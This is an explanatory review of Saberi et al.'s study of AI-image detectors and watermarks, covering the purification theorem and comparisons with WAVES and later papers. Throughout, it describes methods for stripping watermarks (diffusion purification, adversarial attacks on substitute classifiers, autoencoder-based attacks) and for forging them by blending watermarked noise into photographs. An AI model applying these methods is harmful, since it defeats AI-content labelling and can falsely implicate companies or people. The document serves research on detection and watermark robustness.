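# Saberi et al. on the limits of AI-image detectors and the robustness of image watermarks

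## What the paper asks, and how it measures detectors and watermarks

An AI-image detector is a program that estimates whether a generative AI model made an image. There are two main ways to build one. The company behind an image generator can add a watermark to every picture the generator produces. A watermark is a signal too faint for people to notice, which a detector can find using a secret key that the company keeps. If the company does not cooperate, engineers can train a deepfake classifier on real and fake images, so that it learns to recognize whatever traces the generators leave behind.

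Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) criticize such classifiers in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content. They write that reported error rates come from limited datasets and typically stay above one in a thousand, that nobody can guarantee the rate of false alarms, and that a classifier that worked on older generators performs worse on newer ones. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a website that receives a million real photographs a day could wrongly flag a thousand of them as AI-generated.

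According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, EU law has required providers of generative AI to put robust, machine-readable marks on their output since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. A watermark is one way to comply. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use to check for the invisible watermark used by Google and partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA.

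Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* whether either kind of detector holds up against someone trying to fool it. The seven authors, all computer scientists at the University of Maryland, posted a preprint in September 2023 and presented the final version in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

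Saberi et al. make four claims. They prove that once someone has added random noise to images and removed it with a diffusion model (a common kind of image generator), no detector of faint watermarks can keep both its misses and its false alarms low. Some stronger watermarks survive this treatment, so for these the authors trained a classifier on watermarked samples to stand in for the real detector, and found small image changes that fooled both. They also made real photographs pass as watermarked by blending in a watermarked image of pure noise. Lastly, they prove that a deepfake classifier's tolerance to noise limits its accuracy, and limits it more as fakes come to resemble real images.

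### Two ways to be wrong

Saberi and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}$ for the distribution of images that carry a watermark with one particular key, and $\mathcal{R}$ for the distribution of images without a watermark. A detector $D$ returns 1 for "watermarked" and 0 for "not watermarked". Its evasion error $e_0$ and its spoofing error $e_1$ are

$$e_0(\mathcal{F}, D) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{F}}[D(x) = 0], \qquad e_1(\mathcal{R}, D) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{R}}[D(x) = 1].$$

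Evasion error is the share of watermarked images that the detector classifies as unmarked, and spoofing error is the share of unmarked images that it classifies as watermarked. Both include mistakes that nobody intended. An image that lost its watermark when a website compressed it counts towards evasion error, and an ordinary photograph that happens to trigger the detector counts towards spoofing error. The authors label evasion "type I" and spoofing "type II", though most statisticians would number them the other way round, with the false alarm as type I. Unmarked images can also be AI-generated, since some generators add no watermark, and even a perfect watermark detector would not flag these.

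The detector produces a confidence score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as watermarked. In an invented example with 100 marked and 100 unmarked images, a threshold of 0.5 might miss 10 marked images and flag 8 unmarked ones, for an evasion error of 10% and a spoofing error of 8%. With the same images and watermark, raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves only 1 false alarm, but the detector now misses 30 marked images. At 0.3 it misses only 2 but raises 20 false alarms. A news agency worried about wrongly accusing its own photographers would choose 0.8 and accept the missed images.

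Saberi and colleagues report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to avoid judging a watermark by one arbitrary threshold. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of marked images that the detector catches ($1 - e_0$) against the spoofing error. The area under it is the chance that a random marked image scores higher than a random unmarked one. Suppose three marked images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unmarked ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The marked image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, marked images tend to score lower than unmarked ones.

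The AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all genuine photographs. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC but a poor catch rate at the strict thresholds a real service needs. Saberi and colleagues plot the whole curves, which helps, but their noise-removal tests use 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a watermarked counterpart of each. With 100 unmarked images, the smallest observable spoofing error above zero is 1%, so these tests cannot measure how a detector performs when only one false alarm in a million is allowed.

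### How a diffusion model works, and where a watermark can go

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random (Gaussian) noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon.$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much image and how much noise go into the mixture. It falls from 1, where the image is clean, towards 0, where only noise remains. At 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. Subtracting that estimate leaves a guess at the clean image, which is poor if there was a lot of noise. The model therefore works in small steps, in which it makes a guess, puts back slightly less noise than before, and guesses again. This process produces a new picture if it starts from pure noise, or a near-copy of an existing picture if it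 starts from a noisy version of that picture. Making a near-copy this way is called diffusion purification, which the paper uses to attack faint watermarks.

Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do all this in a latent space and convert the result to pixels at the end. A latent space is an internal numerical representation that a neural network computes from an image.

Older watermarking methods add a faint pattern to a finished image. DwtDct, one of the methods in the paper, splits the image into frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark down to fine texture, slightly changes some of them according to the key, and turns the result back into pixels. DwtDctSvd adds a further matrix decomposition. RivaGAN and StegaStamp use two neural networks trained together, one to write a string of bits into the image and the other to read it back. In most of the tests, the key is 64 bits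 long, and the detector's score reflects how well the bits it recovers match the key. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance.

In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, also from the University of Maryland, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) instead put the pattern into the starting noise, before there is any picture. They take the Fourier transform of the noise, which describes it as a sum of waves, and overwrite a circular patch around the lowest frequencies with a key made of concentric rings, each with one constant value. Then they transform the noise back and run the generator as usual.

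Detection uses DDIM, a common way to run a diffusion model. DDIM adds no new randomness during generation, so its steps can be approximately reversed to estimate the noise an image came from. The model's owner does this without knowing the text prompt, then takes the Fourier transform of the estimate and measures its average distance from the key inside the circular patch. If the distance is below a threshold, the image counts as watermarked.

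The rings help the watermark survive rotation, because rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, and concentric rings look the same after any rotation. Wen and colleagues draw the ring values from a Gaussian distribution to keep the altered noise close to the noise the generator normally starts from. They also derive a statistical test that gives the probability of an unmarked image matching the rings at least as closely as the tested image does. The owner can use this test to set the threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms.

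### Sorting watermarks by how much they change

Saberi and colleagues divide watermarks into "low" and "high" perturbation budget, according to how much they change an image. Their proof about noise removal uses the Wasserstein distance between marked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average distance between paired samples of the two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. Because that is hard to compute, they instead measured the average distance between each watermarked image and its unmarked counterpart. This is one possible pairing, so the result is always at least as large as the Wasserstein distance.

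The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. Saberi et al. repeated the measurement in the latent space of VQGAN, a network that compresses images.

| Watermark | Average distance, image space | Average distance, latent space | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 8.47 | low |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 5.47 | low |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 6.67 | low |
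| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 13.84 | low |
| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 118.17 | high |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 52.81 | high |

The two columns use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a column. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1, the first column's figures correspond to a typical change in each value of about 1% of the full range for RivaGAN (4.19), about 4% for StegaStamp (17.40) and about 27% for Tree-Ring (117.58).

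The four faint watermarks group together whether distance is measured in image space or latent space. Saberi and colleagues sort watermarks by image distance, and StegaStamp's is 2.4 times WatermarkDM's but less than a sixth of Tree-Ring's, so it could just as well be called the strongest of the faint ones. In latent space, StegaStamp has the largest distance, more than twice Tree-Ring's. Saberi and colleagues keep it in the high group but acknowledge the awkward fit. They say noise removal in image space works fairly well against StegaStamp partly because its image distance is modest. A watermark's "perturbation budget" therefore depends on the space in which it is measured, and an attacker can choose the space in which to add noise.

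Tree-Ring is a worse problem for the division. A hidden pattern that shifted every colour value by a quarter of its range would be obvious, but people overlook Tree-Ring because it doesn't lay a pattern over the picture. It changes the starting noise, which changes the picture that comes out, so the 117.58 is the distance between two different pictures, one marked and one not. Saberi and colleagues say in their appendix that the marked and unmarked versions may look dissimilar, and attribute this to their plain captions, such as "a photo of a" followed by the ImageNet label. Better captions might bring the two versions closer, but they would still be different pictures.

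This also weakens the step from the measured distance to the Wasserstein distance. If we randomly pair pictures from two unwatermarked batches made by the same generator, the average distance between paired pictures will be large because the pictures differ, but the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is zero because both batches come from the same one. Tree-Ring is designed to come close to this case by making marked pictures look like ordinary outputs of the generator. So the measured distance doesn't show how far apart the marked and unmarked distributions are, and it cannot by itself explain why Tree-Ring resists noise removal.

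### What each attacker needs

How much an attack matters depends on what the attacker needs. Noise removal requires only the image and a diffusion model, which anyone can download. The attacker doesn't need a key or a detector, and doesn't need to know which watermark is there. Saberi et al. call this a "no-box" attack.

Training a stand-in for the detector requires a collection of images with the same watermark, which Saberi and colleagues suggest gathering from the internet. They used 7,500 watermarked and 7,500 unwatermarked images. Their StegaStamp collection was a little better than what an attacker could gather, because it included ImageNet photographs both with and without the watermark, and an attacker collecting watermarked images from the web would not usually have the originals. For Tree-Ring, they found that it made no difference whether the unwatermarked images were ImageNet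 photographs or came from the generator.

To fake a watermark, the attacker needs "black-box" access to the watermarking method, meaning they can submit an image and get a marked one back without seeing how the method works.

None of the three attackers needs to query the detector or know its inner workings, whereas earlier attacks required one or the other. Assuming that attackers had no access to the detector was cautious in 2023. An attacker who can use a public detector, such as Google DeepMind's, can also check whether each attempt has worked.

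Saberi and colleagues still call the design of a robust watermark "a challenging, but not necessarily impossible task", and they name three properties it should have. It has to change images enough to survive noise removal. It has to resist naive classification, so that an attacker cannot train an ordinary network on samples to recognize marked images and use it as a substitute for the detector. It also has to resist noise carried over from other watermarked images, because otherwise anyone who obtains a marked image of noise can use it to make a real photograph register as watermarked. They offer no construction that has all three properties and no proof that the three would be enough. The first two are also hard to combine, since a larger change usually gives a classifier more to learn from, although in principle a large change can still look random to everyone without the key.

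## Why adding and removing noise defeats faint watermarks

Saberi and colleagues prove that how well a watermark can survive diffusion purification depends on how close marked and unmarked images were beforehand. If they were close enough, even a detector with the key cannot reliably tell them apart afterwards.

The strength of the attack is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's noise schedule that the attacker runs before starting to remove the noise. In a model with 1,000 steps, $t = 0.2$ means adding noise for 200 steps and removing it for 200. As $t$ rises, the image's share of the mixture of image and noise, $\bar{\alpha}_t$, falls from 1 to 0, although the paper mistakenly defines it as an increasing function.

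Write $\mathcal{F}^t$ and $\mathcal{R}^t$ for the marked and unmarked images after purification, and $\mathsf{W}$ for the Wasserstein distance between the two groups before it. Theorem 1 states that for every detector $D$,

$$e_0(\mathcal{F}^t, D) + e_1(\mathcal{R}^t, D) \;\geq\; 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mathsf{W}}{\sqrt{8}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\right).$$

The left side is evasion error plus spoofing error. The Gauss error function, erf, is 0 at 0 and rises towards 1 as its input grows, so a small distance or heavy noise brings erf close to 0 and the right side close to 1. A detector that flags images at random also has errors that sum to 1. If it flags 30% of images, it wrongly flags 30% of the unmarked ones and misses 70% of the marked ones.

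### The proof

Take one marked image and one unmarked image, a distance $d$ apart. Adding noise turns each into a cloud of possible noisy images. The mixing formula also shrinks both pictures, so the centres of the clouds are $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,d$ apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ in every direction. The best way to guess which cloud a noisy image came from is to see which centre is nearer, and how often that works depends only on the ratio of distance to spread. Total variation measures this. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and for these two clouds it equals

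$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{8}}\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\right).$$

A detector has to separate two whole collections of images, so the next step is to pair images across the collections in the way that gives the smallest average distance, $\mathsf{W}$. The total variation between the noisy collections is at most the average over the pairs, because no event can separate the collections better than it separates the pairs on average. The error function flattens as it rises (it is concave), so its average over the pairs is at most its value at the average distance. Replacing $d$ with $\mathsf{W}$ in the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the total variation between the collections. For example, suppose half the pairs are identical and the other half are 2 apart. At $t = 0.2$, with the noise schedule used below, the average total variation is 0.43, while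 the formula gives 0.54 for the average distance of 1.

Then the attacker removes the noise. This cannot make watermarked and unwatermarked images easier to tell apart, because anyone who could separate the denoised images could have separated the noisy ones by denoising them first. The bound therefore holds for any denoiser. A better denoiser still helps the attacker, who can add more noise before the final image noticeably degrades.

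The last step is to connect total variation to errors. Flagging an image is an event with probability $1 - e_0$ for marked images and $e_1$ for unmarked ones. The difference, $1 - e_0 - e_1$, cannot exceed the total variation, and rearranging gives the theorem. The paper's limit on deepfake classifiers reuses most of this argument.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Saberi and colleagues plot the bound for a noise schedule that rises linearly from 0.0008 to 0.0120. The figures below, which are not in their paper, come from putting that schedule into the formula, assuming 1,000 steps and the same distance scale as the paper's measurements.

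| Strength $t$ | $\bar{\alpha}_t$ | Guaranteed error sum, $\mathsf{W} = 1$ | Guaranteed error sum, $\mathsf{W} = 5.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.00006 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

At a distance of 1, the theorem implies that a detector with a 1% false alarm rate after purification at $t = 0.2$ must miss at least 45% of the marked images. But the measured distances for DwtDct and DwtDctSvd are about 5.5, where the theorem's lower bound on detection error stays close to zero until the noise is heavy enough to change the picture considerably.

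The noise is much larger than the watermark overall, but a detector that knew exactly which direction the watermark moved the image in could still detect it. In a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, noise at $t = 0.2$ moves the image a distance of about 250, while a watermark of size 5.5, after shrinking, moves it only 4.5. But the noise is spread over nearly 200,000 directions. The detector could ignore all of them except the watermark's, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.56.

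The measured distances are upper limits on $\mathsf{W}$, so the true guarantee may be higher than the last column suggests. It could also be lower if the distances were measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Many diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, and for those models the distances would need doubling before they go into the formula.

### What happened in the tests

To try the attack on their 100 ImageNet pictures, Saberi and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model built for ImageNet. That suited the attacker, whose denoiser was trained on the kind of picture it had to restore. Besides the six watermarks in the distance table, they tested MBRS, a neural-network method trained to survive JPEG compression. These are the AUROC scores after the attack:

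| Watermark | $t = 0.1$ | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDct | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.539 |
| DwtDctSvd | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| RivaGAN | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
| WatermarkDM | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| MBRS | 0.914 | 0.614 | 0.536 |
| StegaStamp | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

Detection of DwtDct and DwtDctSvd was close to guessing even at the weakest setting. Detection of WatermarkDM and MBRS held up at $t = 0.1$ but failed at 0.2. The gap between the faint group and the other two is wide, but how much a watermark changes an image doesn't predict the order within the faint group. RivaGAN changes images least, yet it did better than DwtDct at every strength.

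The attack mostly works by lowering the scores of marked images. It does not consistently raise the scores of unmarked ones, because an attacker without the key cannot write the right bits. To test whether the detector's owner could undo the damage, the authors tried blurring the attacked images, compressing them and purifying them a second time before detection, but none of these restored a lost watermark.

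The attack degrades the image. Saberi et al. compared each marked picture before and after the attack using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels that is higher when two images are closer. For the faint watermarks it was about 30 at $t = 0.1$, 26 at $t = 0.2$ and 24 at $t = 0.3$. A ratio of 26 corresponds to a typical change in each colour value of about 5% of the full range. RivaGAN's watermark changes the values by about 1%, so removing it at $t = 0.2$ altered the picture roughly five times as much as adding it. Structural similarity, a second measure on which identical images score 1, was 0.72 to 0.75 for the faint watermarks at $t = 0.2$ and 0.63 to 0.66 at $t = 0.3$.

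The abstract calls these "minimal changes", which is generous given the numbers, although both measures penalize a model for redrawing grass or hair in a slightly different but equally convincing way. The authors warn that $t = 0.3$, the setting at which StegaStamp starts to fail, may alter images too much for some uses.

### Why the detectors did worse than they had to

Faint watermarks failed by far more than the theorem guarantees, at least if the measured distances are used for $\mathsf{W}$. For DwtDct at $t = 0.2$, the theorem's lower bound on the sum of the detector's two error rates is below 0.0001. The AUROC of 0.542 implies a sum of at least 0.92 at every threshold, if the detector's ROC curve has the usual bowed shape.

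This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits the best possible detector. Such a detector might use the exact direction in which the watermark shifted each picture, whereas real detectors read bits with a fixed procedure that wasn't designed for purified images. The proof also counts only the damage from the noise, using the fact that denoising can't help the detector but leaving out how much it can hurt. A diffusion model makes a noisy picture look more like a natural one, so it is unlikely to restore a faint artificial pattern.

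So most of the evidence against the watermarks in the table comes from the experiments. The theorem shows that a better detector can help only up to a point, because enough noise defeats every detector for a given watermark, and the fainter the watermark, the less noise that takes.

The same argument works in a latent space. The attacker converts the image to its latent representation, adds and removes noise there, and converts it back. The bound then uses the distance between the latent representations. Saberi and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion, guided by captions that another model wrote for each image. At $t = 0.5$, the attack drastically changed most images, but not those with Tree-Ring watermarks.

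### A concurrent proof, and a case for Tree-Ring

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, independently proved a similar limit. They suppose that a watermark moves each image by at most $\Delta$, and that the attacker adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the notation used above, their result is

$$e_0 \;\geq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1 - e_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

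where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $L$ describes how much the attacker's encoder stretches or shrinks the watermark, and it is 1 if the noise goes straight onto the pixels.

This curve gives a minimum miss rate for each false-alarm rate, which is more informative than a limit on their sum. For a watermark of size 1 and the amount of noise at $t = 0.2$, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate must miss at least 81% of marked images according to the curve, compared with 45% according to the limit on the sum. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the curve's minimum is 95%. But the curve requires a cap on the change to every image, whereas Theorem 1 requires only the average change over the best pairing.

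Zhao and colleagues also tested a real detector against their theoretical limit. They put DwtDctSvd watermarks on 500 everyday photographs and set the noise at 1.16 times the size of the watermark. By their formula, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate should then miss at least 93% of the watermarked images, and the real one did worse. Across their wider tests, adding noise and rebuilding the image, which they call regeneration, removed more than 99% of the DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN watermarks. Only a diffusion model with a lot of noise defeated StegaStamp, much as Saberi and colleagues found.

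Regeneration barely weakened Tree-Ring. After 60 noise steps, its detector still caught every marked image made from one set of captions and 99.8% of those made from another, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Zhao and colleagues call Tree-Ring a semantic watermark, meaning it changes the picture but keeps its content, and they urged researchers and companies to move to watermarks of this type. Their proof is consistent with that advice, since it covers only watermarked images that stay within a small distance of the originals. Tree-Ring probably resists removal because its pattern helps shape the picture from the start, and purification is meant to preserve that picture.

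### A stricter test of Tree-Ring

An, Ding and colleagues (2024), including two of Tree-Ring's designers, came to the opposite conclusion about Tree-Ring in *WAVES*, a benchmark that tests watermarks against 26 attacks. The attacks include ordinary distortions such as cropping, several kinds of regeneration, and tiny changes designed to fool neural networks. The benchmark uses three collections of 5,000 images each and scores the damage to the images with eight quality measures. It allows detectors to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of unmarked images.

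For regeneration, the team used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one that had made the marked pictures, as an attacker without access to the original model might have to. Averaged over five strengths from 40 to 200 noise steps, the detection rate was 61% for Tree-Ring and 94% for StegaStamp. Stable Signature's designers train its watermark into the generator's decoder, which turns latents into pixels. Its detection rate dropped to 0.1% because regeneration passes the image through a different decoder that was not trained to add the watermark. Running the noise cycle four times, with less noise each time, cut Tree-Ring's detection rate to 44% but damaged the pictures more. The team also tested MBRS and a version of DwtDct and found both vulnerable to regeneration, in line with the earlier papers.

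The choice of metric partly explains how a watermark can have an AUROC of 0.976 in one study and go undetected in 39% of images in another. If the scores of marked and unmarked images follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.976 catches about 68% of marked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only 38% at 0.1%. For Tree-Ring's AUROC of 0.928 at $t = 0.3$, the same calculation gives 40% and 15%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the *WAVES* team chose its metric because a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many marked images at low false-alarm rates.

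The metric cannot fully explain the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who also fixed a false-alarm rate. Their rate was ten times looser, which made the test easier, and their attack was weaker, since its 60 noise steps are near the bottom of the range in *WAVES*. Together, the three studies suggest that Tree-Ring survives light purification well but becomes steadily harder to detect as the noise grows, so any claim that it is robust should state the attack strength and the false-alarm rate.

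### Why the starting noise is a fragile place for a watermark

A 2026 paper from Academia Sinica in Taiwan offers a reason for this decline. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, study methods that, like Tree-Ring, hide the pattern in a diffusion model's latent space. To read the pattern, the detector has to run the model backwards, and this inversion can magnify small differences between images. They show that it stretches a difference by at most

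$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_T}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_0}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\bar{\alpha}_T$ describe the schedule's first step and its end. With the schedule that Saberi and colleagues plotted, the limit is about 35. A small change to the picture can therefore become a large error in the recovered pattern.

The detector tolerates such errors up to a threshold, which must be lowered to reduce false alarms. In the team's tests of Tree-Ring, a false-alarm rate of 1% put the threshold at a distance of 77.1 from the true pattern. Watermarked images averaged 53.7 even before any attack, because inversion does not exactly reverse generation. That leaves less than a third of the permitted distance for errors caused by later changes to the image, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would leave even less.

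Yeh and colleagues call this an intrinsic limit, but their main theorem proves less. It puts an upper bound on the error in the recovered pattern, so a watermark is safe if the bound is below the threshold but may or may not survive if the bound is above it. The analysis also assumes an ideal denoiser and a perfectly reversible process, and they admit that neither assumption may hold in practice. One step treats the distribution of noisy images as log-concave, which rules out separate peaks, but a varied collection of pictures could easily have several. Their experiments used only 100 marked images per method.

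In 2023, Zhao and colleagues advised designers to replace pixel-level watermarks with semantic ones, but Yeh and colleagues recommend going back to marking finished images. StegaStamp's results in *WAVES* give this recommendation some support, since StegaStamp marks finished images and resisted regeneration best of the three watermarks. But Theorem 1 applies to finished images too, and StegaStamp's resistance comes from a stronger mark that can leave visible blurring.

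Neither route looks safe against newer attacks. *The watermark that wasn’t there* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, reports that researchers there and at Michigan State defeated 15 watermarking schemes, including Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, by having a diffusion model redraw each scene from a slightly different viewpoint.

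## What an attacker can do with watermarked samples

Noise removal left Tree-Ring and StegaStamp watermarks largely detectable unless it also damaged the image, so Saberi and colleagues attacked these two using a substitute for the detector, a classifier they trained on watermarked samples. An attacker can inspect this classifier's internals, work out which tiny changes to an image would fool it, and hope that the same changes fool the real detector.

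### Fooling the substitute and the detector together

Because the attackers own the substitute network, they can calculate how a small change in any colour value would affect its output. They adjust every value slightly in the direction that makes the network less likely to classify the image as watermarked, then recalculate and repeat, keeping each value within a fixed distance of its original. This produces an adversarial example. It may not work on a network the attackers have never seen, but it often does if both networks rely on similar features.

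The substitutes classified more than 99.8% of new images correctly. Against Tree-Ring, changing each colour value by at most 2/255 was enough to cut the real detector's AUROC to 0.14. That limit is two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 0.8% of the range. RivaGAN typically changes a value by more than that when it adds its faint watermark. Purification at $t = 0.3$ changed the values in Tree-Ring images by about 5% but left the AUROC at 0.928.

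The direction of the change matters much more than its size. When the *WAVES* team added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% to 10% of the colour range, Tree-Ring's detector still detected 98% of marked images on average. The changes Saberi et al. found looked similar across images, and a substitute trained on pictures with plain captions worked on pictures made from captions collected on the web. Both findings suggest the substitute had learned something about the watermark itself.

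StegaStamp was harder to defeat. The table gives the AUROC at three limits, first for the attacked images and then for the same images after the detector's owner purifies them at $t = 0.2$.

| Watermark | Limit on change | After attack | After attack and purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 4/255 | 0.035 | 0.891 |
| Tree-Ring | 8/255 | 0.002 | 0.531 |
| Tree-Ring | 12/255 | 0.001 | 0.074 |
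| StegaStamp | 4/255 | 1.000 | 0.879 |
| StegaStamp | 8/255 | 0.923 | 0.703 |
| StegaStamp | 12/255 | 0.492 | 0.566 |

StegaStamp's detector was reduced to guessing only at 12/255, where Saberi and colleagues warn that the changes may be visible.

### Why the AUROC can fall below one half

An attack that erased every watermark and did nothing else would make marked and unmarked images score alike, for an AUROC of 0.5. At 0.14, a random unmarked image outscores a random marked one 86% of the time. One reason is that Saberi et al. also attacked the unmarked images, raising their scores while lowering those of the marked images. Their figure therefore combines evasion with spoofing, and it doesn't show what share of marked images would evade a detector with a fixed threshold.

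The attack can also overshoot. In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez (2025) altered only the marked images and still got an AUROC of 0.153 for Tree-Ring, because the starting noise recovered from the attacked images was further from the key than that of ordinary pictures. The owner can't fix this by reversing the detector, since it would then miss nearly every unattacked marked image. Also flagging images that are suspiciously far from the key might help for a while, but an attacker who knew about it could make a smaller change.

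Purification, first proposed as a defence against adversarial examples, helps the watermark's owner in some cases. It scrambles the attacker's changes, while Tree-Ring's pattern mostly survives. For changes of size 4/255, it raised Tree-Ring's AUROC from 0.035 to 0.891. Blurring and JPEG compression did almost nothing. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.891 means catching only about 28% of marked images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Purification recovered much less against larger changes. For StegaStamp, it did more harm than good at 4/255 and 8/255 because it also weakens that watermark.

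### Where the attacker gets unmarked images

To train a substitute classifier, an attacker needs both watermarked and unwatermarked images. A company that watermarks everything its generator produces will not supply unwatermarked ones, and an attacker who could get them from the same generator would have no need to remove a watermark. Saberi et al. found that ordinary photographs work just as well for Tree-Ring, which would solve this problem, but their published results come from substitutes trained on unwatermarked generated images.

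*WAVES* reported a different result. It trained substitute classifiers in three ways and used them to attack Tree-Ring at four perturbation limits from 2/255 to 8/255, with the benchmark's usual false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The average detection rate fell to 50% when the substitute was trained with unmarked pictures from the same generator, but stayed at 100% when it was trained with photographs instead. The substitute trained with photographs was almost perfectly accurate on new images, but it had probably learned to tell photographs from generated pictures, which is easier and doesn't help find the watermark.

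In the third version, the attacker had no unmarked images. If a service gives each customer a different key, an attacker can collect images from two customers and train a network to tell the two sets apart. This attack cut the detection rate to 49%, about as low as with the unmarked originals. It didn't let the attacker frame a chosen customer, though. In a simulated service with 100 customers, the strongest attack shifted the blame to the intended customer 0.7% of the time, which is no better than picking one of the other 99 at random.

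Lin and Juarez, at the University of Edinburgh, repeated the disputed test with photographs and got a result closer to the one Saberi et al. described. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to 49% with photographs and 53% with unmarked generated images. Lin and Juarez allowed ten times as many false alarms as the *WAVES* team, which should have made detection easier, so the threshold cannot explain why their attack worked and the other failed. They suspect that the results differed because the two teams trained the classifier differently. If so, the failed attack in *WAVES* is weak evidence that the watermark is safe, because an attacker can try several ways of training.

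Their own attack was much stronger. It used the generator's public autoencoder, the network that converts images to latents and back. With photographs as the unmarked examples, it cut detection from 97% to 4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the changes were imperceptible. Detection was 13% when they used a fine-tuned relative of that autoencoder and 49% when they used an unrelated one. *WAVES* reports a similar pattern for an attack that needs no watermarked samples and moves an image's latent representation away from its original value. Average detection fell to 45% with the generator's own autoencoder but stayed between 89% and 95% with other networks.

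A company could therefore make Tree-Ring harder to remove by keeping its autoencoder private. Lin and Juarez point out that many companies reuse or publish theirs, partly because training a new one is expensive.

Saberi et al. also criticize researchers for testing detectors on equal numbers of watermarked and unmarked images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images carry a Tree-Ring watermark. At the rates they measured, a detector would correctly flag 97 images and wrongly flag 99, so about half its flags would be false even without an attack. If attackers attacked every watermarked image, the detector would correctly flag about 4 and still wrongly flag 99.

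### Does StegaStamp resist the attack?

In *WAVES*, none of the three substitutes had any measurable effect on StegaStamp. But the team only tested perturbations up to 8/255, while Saberi and colleagues reduced StegaStamp's detector to chance-level performance at 12/255.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict at 8/255. Saberi et al. report an AUROC of 0.923 there. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to catching only about 14% of marked images at the false-alarm rate used in *WAVES*, where the detector caught practically all of them. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier study also altered unmarked images, which raises the threshold needed to avoid false alarms. Saberi et al. also ran a longer search for each change. In both studies, defeating StegaStamp this way requires changes that people may notice.

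### Making a real photograph look watermarked

To fake a watermark, Saberi and colleagues asked the watermarking method to mark an image of random noise, then blended the result into a real photograph. For Tree-Ring, which can only mark pictures as it generates them, they prompted the generator for "a noisy image". Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSeal*, write the blend as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, w + (1 - \lambda)\, x,$$

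where $x$ is the photograph, $w$ is the marked noise and $\lambda$ is the share of noise in the mixture. Noise has no subject of its own, so the photograph stays recognizable. The watermark comes along at reduced strength, and that can be enough. A photograph usually favours the key no more than chance would, so even a diluted signal can tip the detector's score. A larger $\lambda$ makes the signal stronger and the photograph grainier.

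The AUROC fell for every watermark Saberi et al. tested, as did the detection rate at strict thresholds. RivaGAN resisted best, but even some RivaGAN forgeries passed at low false-alarm rates. The test also cropped and rotated images at random, which makes the curves harder to interpret. Even without forgery, rotation is a serious problem for some watermarks. In *WAVES*, rotating images by 9 to 45 degrees cut StegaStamp's average detection rate to 36%.

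Saberi and colleagues worry about someone adding a company's watermark to an obscene image, so that the company appears to have generated it and loses customers' trust. Zhou and colleagues argue that forgery does more damage than removal, because removing a watermark only makes an image untraceable, while forging one gets somebody blamed for an image they didn't make. That is reasonable if the watermark is meant to identify the source, but removal is at least as bad if it is meant to warn people about fakes. In that case, forgery also creates a different problem, since anyone embarrassed by a genuine photograph could add a watermark to it and call it AI-generated.

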